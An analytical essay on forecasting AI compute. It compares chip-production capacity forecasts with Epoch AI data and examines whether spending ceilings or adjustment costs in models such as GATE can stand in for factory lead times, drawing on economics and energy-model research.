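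The figures for 2027 look a little generous. Performance per unit of silicon is 2.4 instead of the trend's 2.2 because Dean expects AI to help design specialised chips, but factories would have to produce those chips in volume almost at once. The stock also grows by the full 60 million, so nothing drops out of use, whereas about 17% of the opening stock does in 2026. The same rate in 2027 would leave a stock of 93 million instead of 100 million.

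This model calculates spending instead of capping it. Spending nearly quadruples between 2024 and 2027 because the factories can make that much hardware and Dean expects demand for it to hold up.

### How the forecast has done

Dean forecast 18 million H100-equivalents drawing 15 gigawatts by the end of 2025, his first checkpoint. The database behind The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) showed more than 15 million drawing more than 10 gigawatts in early January. The gap may be partly because the database includes chips from only five designers.

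According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, faster than the 2.2-fold Dean expected in his table. The capacity of all chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 15 million H100-equivalents would grow in a year to 39 million at the end of 2026, close to his 40 million. Dean was also right to expect slower growth than in earlier years. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

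Dean's choice of bottleneck was right for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) states that these two inputs, not processor silicon, limited production. The designers used only about 12% of advanced silicon, which is Dean's 3% doubled twice.

Dean was too optimistic about 2026, when TSMC could not make enough advanced wafers. Comparing AI's share with total capacity assumes that the rest is available, but phone and computer makers were using most of it. If AI's needs grew 1.65-fold in 2026, they would rise from 12% to 20% of the previous year's wafer capacity. That eight-point increase would use more than half of the 15% that Dean expected TSMC to add, leaving the remainder for everyone else's growth.

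There are signs that the industry is reaching Dean's totals with fewer machines and better chips. The research firm DIGITIMES expects shipments of AI servers with high-bandwidth memory to rise 56% in 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵* (聯合新聞網, 2026). Dean's table has silicon output rising 78%. The comparison is rough because servers hold different numbers of chips. Shipments of the AI chips that Broadcom makes for Google show the effect more clearly. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that their total computing capacity doubled.

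Dean also forecast that the leading AI company's share of the world's compute would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each increase their power capacity 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026, and it estimates that this means about fourfold growth in compute, measured in H100-equivalents.

### From memory to AI agents

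In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many AI agents the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model that works through tasks such as writing software. Li and Bye (2026) summarise the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits chip production. They then calculate how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia processor, that memory is enough for, and multiply by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once.

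Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable current models. An agent can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

The summary doesn't give the number of processors, but published benchmarks allow a guess. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once. If Epoch AI used a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, Dean's figure for the previous Nvidia chip, that is 83 million H100-equivalents for the three years, compared with 96 million in Dean's table. The two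 counts, made eighteen months apart from different inputs, seem to agree within about 15%. Later chips will perform more operations with the same memory, so the true gap could be smaller or even reversed.

On the same guess, one GB300 runs between one and five of the most capable agents, or 57.5 of the cheaper ones. The number of agents therefore depends far more on which model they use than on any plausible error in the chip count.

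How much work a chip can do for agents is also hard to measure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an index that Epoch AI published in November to estimate this. The index accounts for memory and the links between chips, and it assumes that each agent keeps 262,000 tokens (word fragments) in memory. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw operations. When Epoch AI tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 chip reached only about half the predicted throughput. The index also rates a GB300 at eight times an older H200, while the benchmark that Wccftech reported shows a gap of about 40 times.

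Li and Bye warn that data-center construction could delay use of the hardware, but their count of agents includes no lead time after the memory ships. A memory stack delivered in late 2027 therefore adds to the count even if it sits in a warehouse for half of 2028.

### Missing plans, prices and data

Capacity models work best over the two or three years for which suppliers have announced plans. In April 2025, Dean forecast that after 2027 wafer shortages would cut annual growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. He could not have known about the 3-nanometer fabs that TSMC announced in 2026, so his figure for the later years is partly a forecast of what chipmakers would decide.

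Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work and extends it to 2031. A draft starts with a newer AI Futures Project estimate of 300 gigawatts of AI hardware in 2030, then extrapolates the trend along an S-shaped curve to reach 373 gigawatts in 2031. The draft also checks this figure against manufacturing capacity. About 700 extreme ultraviolet machines should exist by 2031, and they could in theory make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI hardware from 2026 onwards. That limit is more than twice the forecast, so the check rules out very little.

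Modellers also tend to leave out how demand affects prices. Dean assumes the cost of an H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027 regardless of demand. But Epoch AI estimates that memory, which is scarce, rose from 52% to 63% of AI chip component costs between early 2024 and late 2025. Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028 and customers to pay more, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

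Higher prices can raise output even without new factories, because memory makers move wafers from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that AI uses. *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, a summary on the Russian technology site Megaobzor, reports industry forecasts that total memory wafers will grow only about 12% a year in 2027 and 2028, while Samsung and SK Hynix together will deliver 47% more high-bandwidth memory in 2027 than in 2026. The planned switch accounts for most of the difference. This is still well short of the yearly doubling that Dean assumed before his adjustment for difficulty, so his forecast may be too high for 2027.

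Prices also affect demand for hardware. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served paying customers at today's prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year, and they acknowledge that demand may not keep up. Today's prices are also unlikely to last, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If prices fall faster than use grows, buyers will cancel hardware orders, and factories will make less than a capacity model allows.

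Capacity models are hard to build mainly because companies don't publish the data required. Nvidia doesn't report how many of each chip it sells, so Epoch AI estimates this from revenue and prices, as it does for Google's chips. It can check the result against only one company disclosure, of 4 million chips from one generation and 3 million from the next through October 2025. To estimate memory, Epoch AI also had to guess how fast buyers moved from the H100 to the H200, which has 76% more memory, because Nvidia's accounts combine the two. It did this by fitting a curve to six public data points. A capacity model that uses these estimates still depends on spending divided by price, at least for its starting point.

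### Time to build

Economists have had equations for a lead time since 1982, when Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*. They wanted to explain booms and recessions, and they argued that it matters that nobody can build a ship or a factory in a day. They proposed their equations as an alternative to adjustment costs:

K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + S₁(t)

Sⱼ(t+1) = Sⱼ₊₁(t), for j from 1 to J − 1

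I(t) = φ₁S₁(t) + φ₂S₂(t) + … + φ_J S_J(t)

K is the capital ready for use, δ is depreciation, and Sⱼ is the number of projects j periods from completion. A project takes J periods, and φⱼ is the share of its cost due with j periods left, so the shares add up to 1. In the middle equation, every project moves one stage closer to completion each period. In Kydland and Prescott's simulations, a project takes four quarters, and the builder pays 25% of the cost in each quarter.

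For example, suppose a fab takes two years to build and costs $20 billion, with 30% spent on the shell in the first year, in line with VerWey's estimate, and 70% on tools in the second. Chipmakers have long started 10 fabs a year, and from year 1 they start 20 a year.

| Year | Fabs started | Spending | Fabs opening at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | $200 billion | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | $260 billion | 10 |
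| 2 | 20 | $400 billion | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | $400 billion | 20 |

Spending doubles by year 2, but the extra fabs open only in year 3. Dividing spending by the price of a fab would give 13 new fabs in year 1 and 20 in year 2, but only 10 open in each year. The price of a fab stays the same however many the chipmakers start, and paying more doesn't finish one sooner.

Neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model has such a queue of unfinished factories. A modeller who added one would have to decide whether companies can speed up, pause or abandon projects. The equations don't allow any of these, which is more realistic for a half-built clean room than for tools that have been ordered but not shipped.

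### A lead time that grows with scale

A fixed lead time delays growth but doesn't slow it permanently, because chipmakers who foresee demand can order ahead. A lasting slowdown requires the lead time itself to grow.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times grow as AI developers scale up their compute. Returns on AI are uncertain, so investors would rather expand in steps and look at the results than commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. Larger steps take longer to build, which delays the results. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and Epoch AI estimated it was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With growing lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

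The evidence for the rule is a list of what a developer has to wait for at each level of investment.

| What limits the developer | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting processors | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying processors | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
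| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A straight line through the midpoints, with renting placed at $30 million, rises by 1.0 years for each tenfold increase, so the rule describes the list well. But the slope depends a lot on the last row, and without that row it is only about nine months. Epoch AI's own figures vary similarly. Epoch AI gives the rule as a year, but later considers the possibility that lead times grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase.

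Construction times vary more between projects than the rule implies. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion project should take four to five years. Size explains some of the difference, as do site, power supply and urgency.

The new-fab row has a different problem, because TSMC builds fabs for all its customers at once and no single developer commissions them. Whether a developer with $300 billion to spend has to wait four or five years depends on how much of that demand TSMC foresaw.

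### Testing the move from 2030 to 2035

The simplest way to apply the rule is to add the extra lead time to the date that the trend gives. If C₀ is today's compute and g its yearly growth factor, then reaching a level C takes

log(C/C₀) ÷ log g + a × log₁₀(C/C₀) years,

where a is the extra lead time per tenfold increase. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase. It takes 5.3 years at 2.2-fold growth, and the one-year rule adds 1.8 years. The cluster would arrive in late 2032 if OpenAI started in mid-2025, well short of 2035.

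Epoch AI explains that the delays accumulate, and its date for the cluster makes sense if investors approve each 2.2-fold expansion only after the previous one is running. A round normally takes a year, but it takes two years once compute has grown tenfold and almost three near a trillion dollars. Over 5.3 rounds, the extra waiting adds up to about 4.9 years, which puts the cluster in 2035. This calculation is a reconstruction because the article doesn't spell it out, but it fits the article's account of investors who wait to see returns.

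| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if expansions overlap | Delay if each waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |

Whether developers overlap their expansions therefore matters more than whether the rule is eight months or twelve. Epoch AI says they might, because better benchmarks could show investors what a system is worth before anyone sells it, and because a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. Epoch AI also notes that governments or companies could shorten lead times by spending heavily in advance, though it found little evidence on how much time this would save.

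OpenAI's plans so far look more like overlapping expansions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The company forecasts that its data-center capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, so it is committing to the next expansion before it knows the returns on the current one. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI predicted a slowdown too, but from a slower starting trend of 2.2-fold a year.

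The starting trend was an approximation, because Epoch AI inferred the growth of OpenAI's compute stock from its yearly spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. The prediction also concerns a developer's total compute. Epoch AI expected, however, that developers could keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total.

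## Whether a ceiling or a rising cost can reproduce a delay

Capacity and delay models need data that chipmakers rarely publish, so a limit on spending is an attractive shortcut. The argument is that rapid expansion is expensive because factories take time to build, so a formula fitted to that expense will slow the model by about the right amount without a separate delay. The formula can be either a cost that rises with the speed of expansion or a ceiling on growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* takes roughly this approach.

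### Paying to finish early

Spending more does speed up construction somewhat. When the US government rushed to build the Pentagon during the Second World War, crews worked around the clock and the cost rose from a planned $35 million to $63 million. Fernandes and Rigato (2025) use this example in *K Wasn't Built in a Day* to argue that builders choose how fast they build. They tested the claim on records of more than 100,000 Indian construction projects, such as steel plants, airport terminals and office buildings.

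The completed projects took a median of 2.5 years from announcement to completion, and one in ten took ten years or more. Projects that cost ten times as much took about 1.5 times as long, which for a typical project is an extra 1.3 years. That is close to Epoch AI's rule of a year for every tenfold increase in compute. However, Fernandes and Rigato point out that some projects may have cost more because they were late.

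Fernandes and Rigato used a credit squeeze in India to test whether companies control the pace of construction. In 2015 the central bank began audits that made banks set aside more money against bad loans, so companies that relied on the hardest-hit banks could borrow less. These companies finished projects already under way sooner, which should not have happened if technology alone determined construction times. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's exposure raised the chance of completing a project in any given period by 6% and cut the number of new projects by 7.5%. Fernandes and Rigato explain that a company short of credit wants income sooner, and a project near completion is the quickest way to get it. Projects that seemed closest to completion sped up the most.

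The experiment shows that the pace is partly a choice, but the effect is small. If a project is equally likely to finish in every period, a 6% higher chance shortens a 2.5-year wait by less than two months. The records also don't directly measure what the extra speed cost. Fernandes and Rigato assume in their model that each further gain in speed costs more than the last. GATE needs this kind of rising cost, but the companies in Fernandes and Rigato's model still have to wait for their buildings.

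Rapid expansion would also be expensive if lead times got longer whenever many companies were building at once. The evidence is mixed. The survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) cites a sample of firms that took about two years on average to install a facility, with no significant link to the business cycle. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, Time to Build, and the Business Cycle*, Meier (2020) found that time to build varies a good deal, is longer in slumps than in booms, and is lengthened by supply-chain disruptions. Fernandes and Rigato think that Meier's measure, which uses order backlogs, suits equipment better than large structures. For a fab, the two-year average may therefore be a better guide to the building, and Meier's result to the tools.

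### Costs on the level of investment and on its change

Economists write adjustment costs in two ways. A level cost depends on how much a company invests this year relative to the capital it already has. GATE uses a level cost, since its premium depends on additions as a share of the compute stock. A change cost depends on how this year's investment compares with last year's. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005), in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy*, write it as

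K(t+1) = (1 − δ)K(t) + [1 − S(I(t)/I(t−1))] × I(t).

K, δ and I are capital, depreciation and investment, as before, and S is now the share of investment lost to friction. S is zero when investment is unchanged from the previous period and rises when investment increases or decreases.

The two kinds of cost differ for an industry that has a stock of 100 units and adds 50 every year. With a change cost, the industry pays no premium, because it adds the same number of units as the year before. With GATE's level cost, it pays 3.8 times the frictionless price in the first year and continues to pay a premium after that. Davidson's growth ceiling is an extreme form of change cost, in which expansion up to 22% a year costs nothing extra and no amount of money buys faster expansion.

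Christiano and colleagues tested both kinds of cost on American data. They estimated how the economy had responded to unexpected changes in interest rates between 1965 and 1995. After a cut, investment rose gradually, peaked about a year and a half later and was back to normal after about three years. They then fitted their model's parameters to match these estimated responses as closely as possible. With a change cost, the model reproduced the gradual rise in investment. When they refitted it with a level cost, investment peaked in the quarter after the cut and then dropped back quickly, and the whole response was far too weak.

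A level cost doesn't penalize a sudden start, so a company that wants more capital invests most when the news arrives. Roberts (2003), in *Modeling Aggregate Investment*, nevertheless defended level costs. Studies of individual firms had found that companies close 15% to 35% of the gap between their actual and desired capital each year, and he found that the same model could explain how investment in the whole economy responds to output. Suppose a company with 100 units of capital wants 1,000 and closes a quarter of the gap each year. It adds 225 units in the first year, 169 in the second and fewer each year after that. If its factories took three years to build, it would add nothing extra until the fourth year.

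### When a cost on changes matches a delay

Economists have shown that a cost of adjustment can reproduce a delay under certain conditions. *Resuscitating Time-to-Build* (Lucca, 2007) models firms that invest in many projects at once. Each project is worth more when the others are finished, and no firm knows exactly how long a project will take. Investment in this model responds gradually to a shock, and Lucca showed that the model is equivalent, to a first-order approximation, to one in which firms pay a cost for changing their investment. Fernandes and Rigato report that Liu and Tsyvinski proved a similar result in 2023 for supply networks, where adjustment costs on the inputs that firms buy from each other are equivalent to a delay, again to first order.

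These results are the best support for leaving a delay out of a model, but they hold only under certain conditions. Lucca's projects have uncertain lengths, which spreads out their completion, whereas in Kydland and Prescott's equations capacity arrives all at once. The results also concern change costs, so they don't cover GATE's formula, and they don't really cover Davidson's ceiling either. The ceiling doesn't slow a small rise in demand that stays within it, but a three-year lead time delays even a small rise by three years.

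A more serious limitation is the first-order approximation. To make such models solvable, economists replace each curve with the straight line that touches it at the economy's normal state. The line is accurate near that state but can be badly wrong far from it. GATE's formula can be approximated this way for an industry that has a stock of 100 and adds 50 units a year. If the industry raises its spending by 10%, both the line and the formula give 52.3 units. If it raises its spending tenfold, the line gives 261 units and the formula gives 125.

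Christiano and colleagues also used a linear approximation to solve their model, so they needed only one property of S, its curvature at the point where investment doesn't change, which they estimated at 2.48. The simplest curve with that curvature is S = 1.24 × (I(t)/I(t−1) − 1)². A company that raises investment by 10% in a quarter loses 1.2% of it to friction. A company that doubles investment loses 124%, so it ends the quarter with less capital than if it had built nothing. Raising spending by 28% produces the most new capital, 16% more than in the previous quarter, and spending beyond that produces less. Nobody intended the curve for jumps this large, which a takeoff might cause but interest-rate changes don't.

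The straight-line version can be inaccurate even after a small shock, if the shock is permanent. In the estimated model, a temporary 1% rise in the value of installed capital raises investment by 0.4%, but a permanent 1% rise raises it by 55%, because companies look ahead. The friction from that jump is zero to first order, but on the simple curve above it would consume 38% of the investment.

Fitting the cost is also harder if a delay is the real cause. When adjustment costs are the only friction, a company's investment can usually be predicted well from Tobin's Q, the market value of its capital divided by the cost of replacing it. *Gestation Lags for Capital, Cash Flows, and Tobin's Q* (Millar, 2005) models companies whose only friction is the time it takes to plan and build, and finds that Tobin's Q can be a noisy indicator of their investment. A company deciding whether to start a factory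 cares what capital will be worth when the factory opens, which may differ from its value today. A modeller who estimated an adjustment cost from today's chip prices would have the same problem.

The adjustment cost that would imitate a delay can also change over time. In Fernandes and Rigato's model, projects near completion respond differently to higher interest rates than projects that have just begun. The response of investment therefore depends on how many projects are at each stage, and so does the adjustment cost that would imitate it. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model can't calculate this cost because they have no queue of unfinished factories.

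### A tenfold surprise

In an example of these problems for chips, the industry again has a stock of 100 units, adds 50 a year and loses 30% of the stock each year. At the start of year 1, buyers unexpectedly want ten times the usual additions. With GATE's default formula, the planner's spending rises from 187.5 to 1,875 a year, where 1 is the frictionless price of one unit of hardware. With a growth ceiling, additions can rise by at most 50% a year. With a three-year delay, chipmakers order enough factories to make 500 units a year, and these open at the start of year 4.

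| | GATE's formula | 50% growth ceiling | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions, year 1 | 125 | 75 | 50 |
| Additions, year 2 | 192 | 113 | 50 |
| Additions, year 3 | 265 | 169 | 50 |
| Additions, year 4 | 338 | 253 | 500 |
| Additions, year 5 | 407 | 380 | 500 |
| Total, years 1–3 | 583 | 356 | 150 |
| Total, years 1–5 | 1,328 | 989 | 1,150 |
| Stock at end of year 3 | 496 | 319 | 144 |
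| Stock at end of year 5 | 886 | 713 | 920 |

GATE's formula and the ceiling both approximate the delay reasonably well over five years, but not over the first three. Over five years, GATE's formula adds 15% more hardware than the delay and the ceiling adds 14% less. The stock under GATE's formula ends up within 4% of the stock with the delay. Over the first three years, however, GATE's formula adds almost four times as much hardware as the factories can deliver, and the ceiling adds more than twice as much. A modeller who checked only the fifth year would miss this, which matters because half of the takeoffs in Davidson's simulations take less than three years.

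Changing the parameters doesn't solve the problem. At the steep end of Epoch AI's ranges, with an exponent of 5 and a timescale of four years, the same tenfold rise in spending adds about 410 units in three years, which is still 2.8 times too high, and 960 in five years, which is now 17% too low.

A formula that calculates additions from the stock and the spending can't match the delay unless its output changes abruptly at exactly the right point. With the delay, the stock is 134 at the start of year 3 and 144 at the start of year 4, and buyers offer the same money in both years, but additions rise from 50 in year 3 to 500 in year 4. The formula would have almost the same inputs in both years, so without an abrupt change it would give almost the same additions. A growth ceiling has a similar problem, because one that allowed the tenfold increase in year 4 would also allow one in year 1.

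A single three-year delay is a harsh comparison, though, because real projects don't all finish on the same day. Suppose a third of the new capacity opens after two years, a third after three and a third after four. Additions are then 50, 50, 200, 350 and 500, or 300 over three years and still 1,150 over five. The 50% ceiling is much closer to this path, with 356 and 989, but GATE's formula is still far too high in the early years. A ceiling can therefore be a fair substitute for a mixture of lead times, although it still lets additions rise in the first two years, before any new factory has opened.

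### Steady growth

Under steady growth, a rising cost reproduces a delay much better than a ceiling does. Suppose buyers pay in full when they order and the hardware arrives three years later. If additions grow by 20% a year, buyers are paying today for additions 1.7 times as large as today's (1.2³). Someone who didn't know about the delay would compare this year's spending with this year's deliveries and conclude that hardware cost 1.7 times its list price. At a higher growth rate, the apparent premium would be larger. A delay under steady growth therefore looks exactly like a cost that rises with the speed of expansion.

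| Yearly growth of stock and additions | Additions as a share of the stock | Cost multiple, GATE | Apparent cost multiple, three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 80% | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 130% | 16 | 8.0 |

GATE's multiple is 2.0 to 2.3 times the three-year delay's in every row. Halving the frictionless price would remove most of this gap and help correct GATE's double counting of the premium in the H100's price. With that change, the default formula would approximate a three-year delay well under steady growth. The match is probably luck, because Epoch AI started from a building time of about two years. For a two-year delay the match is worse, and the gap widens from 2.3 times at zero growth to 4 times when the stock doubles every year.

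However, the planner in GATE never recovers the premium, whereas with a delay the extra money has bought hardware that has not yet arrived. If growth stopped, buyers would keep receiving that hardware for three years.

A delay can also limit steady growth directly, which is the situation that a growth ceiling describes best. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) considers an industry that expands as fast as its own earnings allow. If construction takes much longer than it takes new capacity to earn back its cost, construction time becomes the bottleneck, because a firm has to wait for one expansion to bring in money before it starts the next. In a simple version without depreciation, each unit of capacity earns enough to buy r new units a year, and these arrive L years later. The steady growth rate g then satisfies

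g = r × e^(−gL).

With r at 1 and a three-year delay, capacity grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year. Without the delay, it would grow at 100%. If capacity becomes ten times as profitable, raising r to 10, growth with the delay rises only to 83%. A ceiling of 35% would be right when r is 1 but far too low when r is 10. It would be too low in both cases if investors paid for new factories without waiting for the old ones to earn the money. AI companies have raised a great deal of money this way.

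### A rise that everyone foresees, and a collapse

If chipmakers learn of the tenfold rise three years ahead, the ranking of the three limits changes, and the delay allows the most units. With a delay, chipmakers order the factories at once and open them the day demand arrives, so buyers get 1,500 units over the next three years. Under the 50% ceiling, additions start to climb when the news comes and total about 1,130 over the same three years. With GATE's formula and a tenfold budget from the day of the news, the total is about 1,210.

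People who foresee demand can plan around a delay, but only partly around a limit on speed. A delay would therefore have little effect in GATE after the first few years, because its default planner foresees everything and would have ordered the factories in time. Real chipmakers have only partial foresight. In 2026, TSMC had customers' forecasts for years ahead but didn't fully believe them.

When spending collapses, a ceiling or a rising cost lets hardware additions fall sooner than a delay would. If buyers cut their spending to a tenth, GATE's formula reduces additions from 50 to 13 in the first year, and the stock falls from 100 to 61 after three years. A growth ceiling doesn't restrict falls, so additions drop to 5 and the stock to 45. With a three-year delay and orders that can't be cancelled, 50 units keep arriving each year and the stock rises to 144 after three years. Additions then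 drop to 5 in the fourth year. A change cost would be a better substitute for the delay, because S penalises cuts as well as increases. The ceiling would also slow the recovery, which would take almost six years at 50% a year even if the old factories were still standing.

Delays can also cause swings that a rising cost tends to smooth out. Chipmakers who order too many fabs in a boom get them in the slump that follows, and then order too few for the next boom. In 1935, Michał Kalecki explained business cycles partly this way. Fernandes and Rigato cite a 1999 proof by Asea and Zak that adding a fixed delay to a standard growth model makes the economy oscillate around its long-run path.

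In a long supply chain, these effects spread from one industry to another. *Echoes and Delays* (Taschereau-Dumouchel and Schaal, 2025) studies an economy in which industries buy from each other and deliveries take time. The delays made shocks last considerably longer, by an amount that varied widely between industries. The worst bottlenecks are industries that are important both as suppliers and as buyers. Chipmaking fits that description, since it depends on many specialised suppliers and almost every data center needs its chips. A single cost formula for all computing hardware can't show whether the delay is in lithography machines, memory or power equipment.

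### Expansion limits in energy models

Energy researchers have faced the same problem for longer. They use models to find the cheapest mix of power plants and other equipment over several decades, and without a limit on expansion, the models add far too much at once. Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini (2024), in *Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment*, modeled European electricity and heating with a planner who could see to 2050 and build without limit. The planner added more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2022, the first year.

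Modellers prevent this in three main ways. Some set a constant limit on yearly additions, whatever the size of the industry. Others let additions grow only in proportion to existing capacity, similar to Davidson's ceiling. Mannhardt and colleagues use a variant in which the limit depends on an industry's accumulated knowledge of how to install a technology. That knowledge fades, so an industry that stops building gets slower.

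Another option is an adjustment cost, as in REMIND, a model of the world's energy system and economy. Two descriptions of REMIND's cost seem to differ on whether it applies to the level of investment or to its change. Ariadne, a German research project on the energy transition, describes mark-ups that increase with the square of yearly capacity additions. IAMC's *Technological change in energy*, part of a guide to such models, instead links the costs to how fast expansion accelerates. A wind industry that installed ten gigawatts every year would pay the mark-up under the first description but no adjustment cost under the second.

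Mannhardt and colleagues checked their limit on expansion against history by starting the model in 2016 and comparing its carbon emissions with the real ones. European electricity and heating emitted 9.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2016 to 2021. The model gave 6.8 billion tonnes for a planner with perfect foresight and no limit, and 10.5 billion for a planner who could see only four years ahead and faced the limit. The second result is much closer, but the two runs differ in both foresight and the limit, so they can't show how much the limit contributed. Emissions also depend on how much people run existing plants. The test is better evidence for short-sighted planning than for any particular limit on expansion.

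Their simulations from 2022 onwards separate the two, and they agree with the chip example. A limit on the speed of building mattered mainly when the need for new capacity came as a surprise. A planner who could see to 2050 kept Europe within its carbon budget despite the limit by starting to build early. A planner with four years of foresight and no limit also stayed within the budget. Emissions exceeded the budget, by 26%, only when four years of foresight was combined with the limit, because the planner noticed the problem late and then couldn't build fast enough. Ten years of foresight were enough to avoid this for a wide range of expansion rates.

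The results depend heavily on the growth limit modellers choose. Mannhardt and colleagues used 10%, 13% and 29% a year, the fastest rates at which offshore wind, onshore wind and solar power had grown. The carbon price that keeps emissions within the budget reaches €168 a tonne in 2050 with no limit and €418 with a limit of 13%. With a limit of 10%, it is more than four times the price without a limit. If every technology could expand as fast as solar panels had, four years of foresight would be enough to stay within the budget.

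*Minimum-regret hydrogen supply chain strategies to foster the energy transition* (2024) tested a similar range of growth limits for European hydrogen production, with a baseline of 20% a year. Lowering the limit to 10% raised the cost of hydrogen by up to €1.5 a kilogram, and raising it to 29% lowered the cost by up to €1.1. The limit had the largest effect on small systems, because a percentage of a small industry allows very little new capacity. The same applies to compute, where a 20% limit allows an industry with 100 units to add 20 and an industry with 1,000 to add 200, even if both could hire the same builders and buy the same machines.

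Some energy models need a limit on building speed because they assume that technologies get cheaper as people build more of them. Without a limit, the planner in such a model would invest heavily in whichever technology improves fastest with experience, and would do so early and impossibly fast. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes a model by Heuberger and colleagues that prevents this with building rates estimated from past data. The chosen rates strongly affected the mix of power plants and the total cost. The review warns that modellers may be replacing an assumption about costs with an assumption about speed.

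That criticism also applies to Davidson, who based his ceiling on past growth in chip production and wartime industry. A historical growth rate reflects the demand, lead times and foresight of its period. From 2011 to 2021, TSMC expanded for customers whose needs it could mostly predict. The same factories and toolmakers might respond more slowly to an unexpected tenfold rise in demand, or faster to a rise they had expected for years.

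## Spending growth against chip output, 2022 to 2026

The AI hardware buildout since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was an unexpected rise in demand of this kind, so it can be used to test the spending limits. The table compares what the largest buyers spent, what they received and what TSMC invested in its own factories.

| Year | Capital spending, five largest buyers | Spending on AI chips | AI computing capacity shipped, in H100-equivalents | TSMC's capital spending |
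|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $170B | $10B | 0.3M | $37B |
| 2023 | $150B | $39B | 1.3M | $30–37B |
| 2024 | $260B | $120B | 5.3M | $30B |
| 2025 | $450B | $196B | 14M | $41B |
| 2026 | $770B (trend) | | 35M (trend) | $60–64B (plan) |

The five buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and their capital spending includes buildings and ordinary servers. Epoch AI found that their combined equipment purchases and new finance leases grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars and projects $770 billion for 2026 if the trend holds. The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 are approximate because they are points on that trend. The 2022 figure comes from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend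 growth since 2022*, which reports a 160% rise over three years in these companies' combined spending.

The chip columns use sales estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which counts chips when suppliers deliver them. This may be some time before anyone switches them on. Most of the estimates' ranges span a factor of about two. The 2025 figure combines 9.7 million H100-equivalents for the first three quarters with about 4.4 million for the fourth, estimated from that quarter's spending. The total is higher than the 11 million Dean forecast for the year. The data include AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from 2024, which exaggerates that year's growth. For Nvidia and Google alone, shipments grew 3.1-fold instead of 4.1-fold.

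Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* says that TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, then rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025. TBPN Digest's *TSMC CapEx bottleneck threatens AI expansion as fab capacity lags surging demand* (2026), a summary of a talk show, reports an analyst's complaint that TSMC's revenue had grown 50% since 2022 but its capital spending only 10%.

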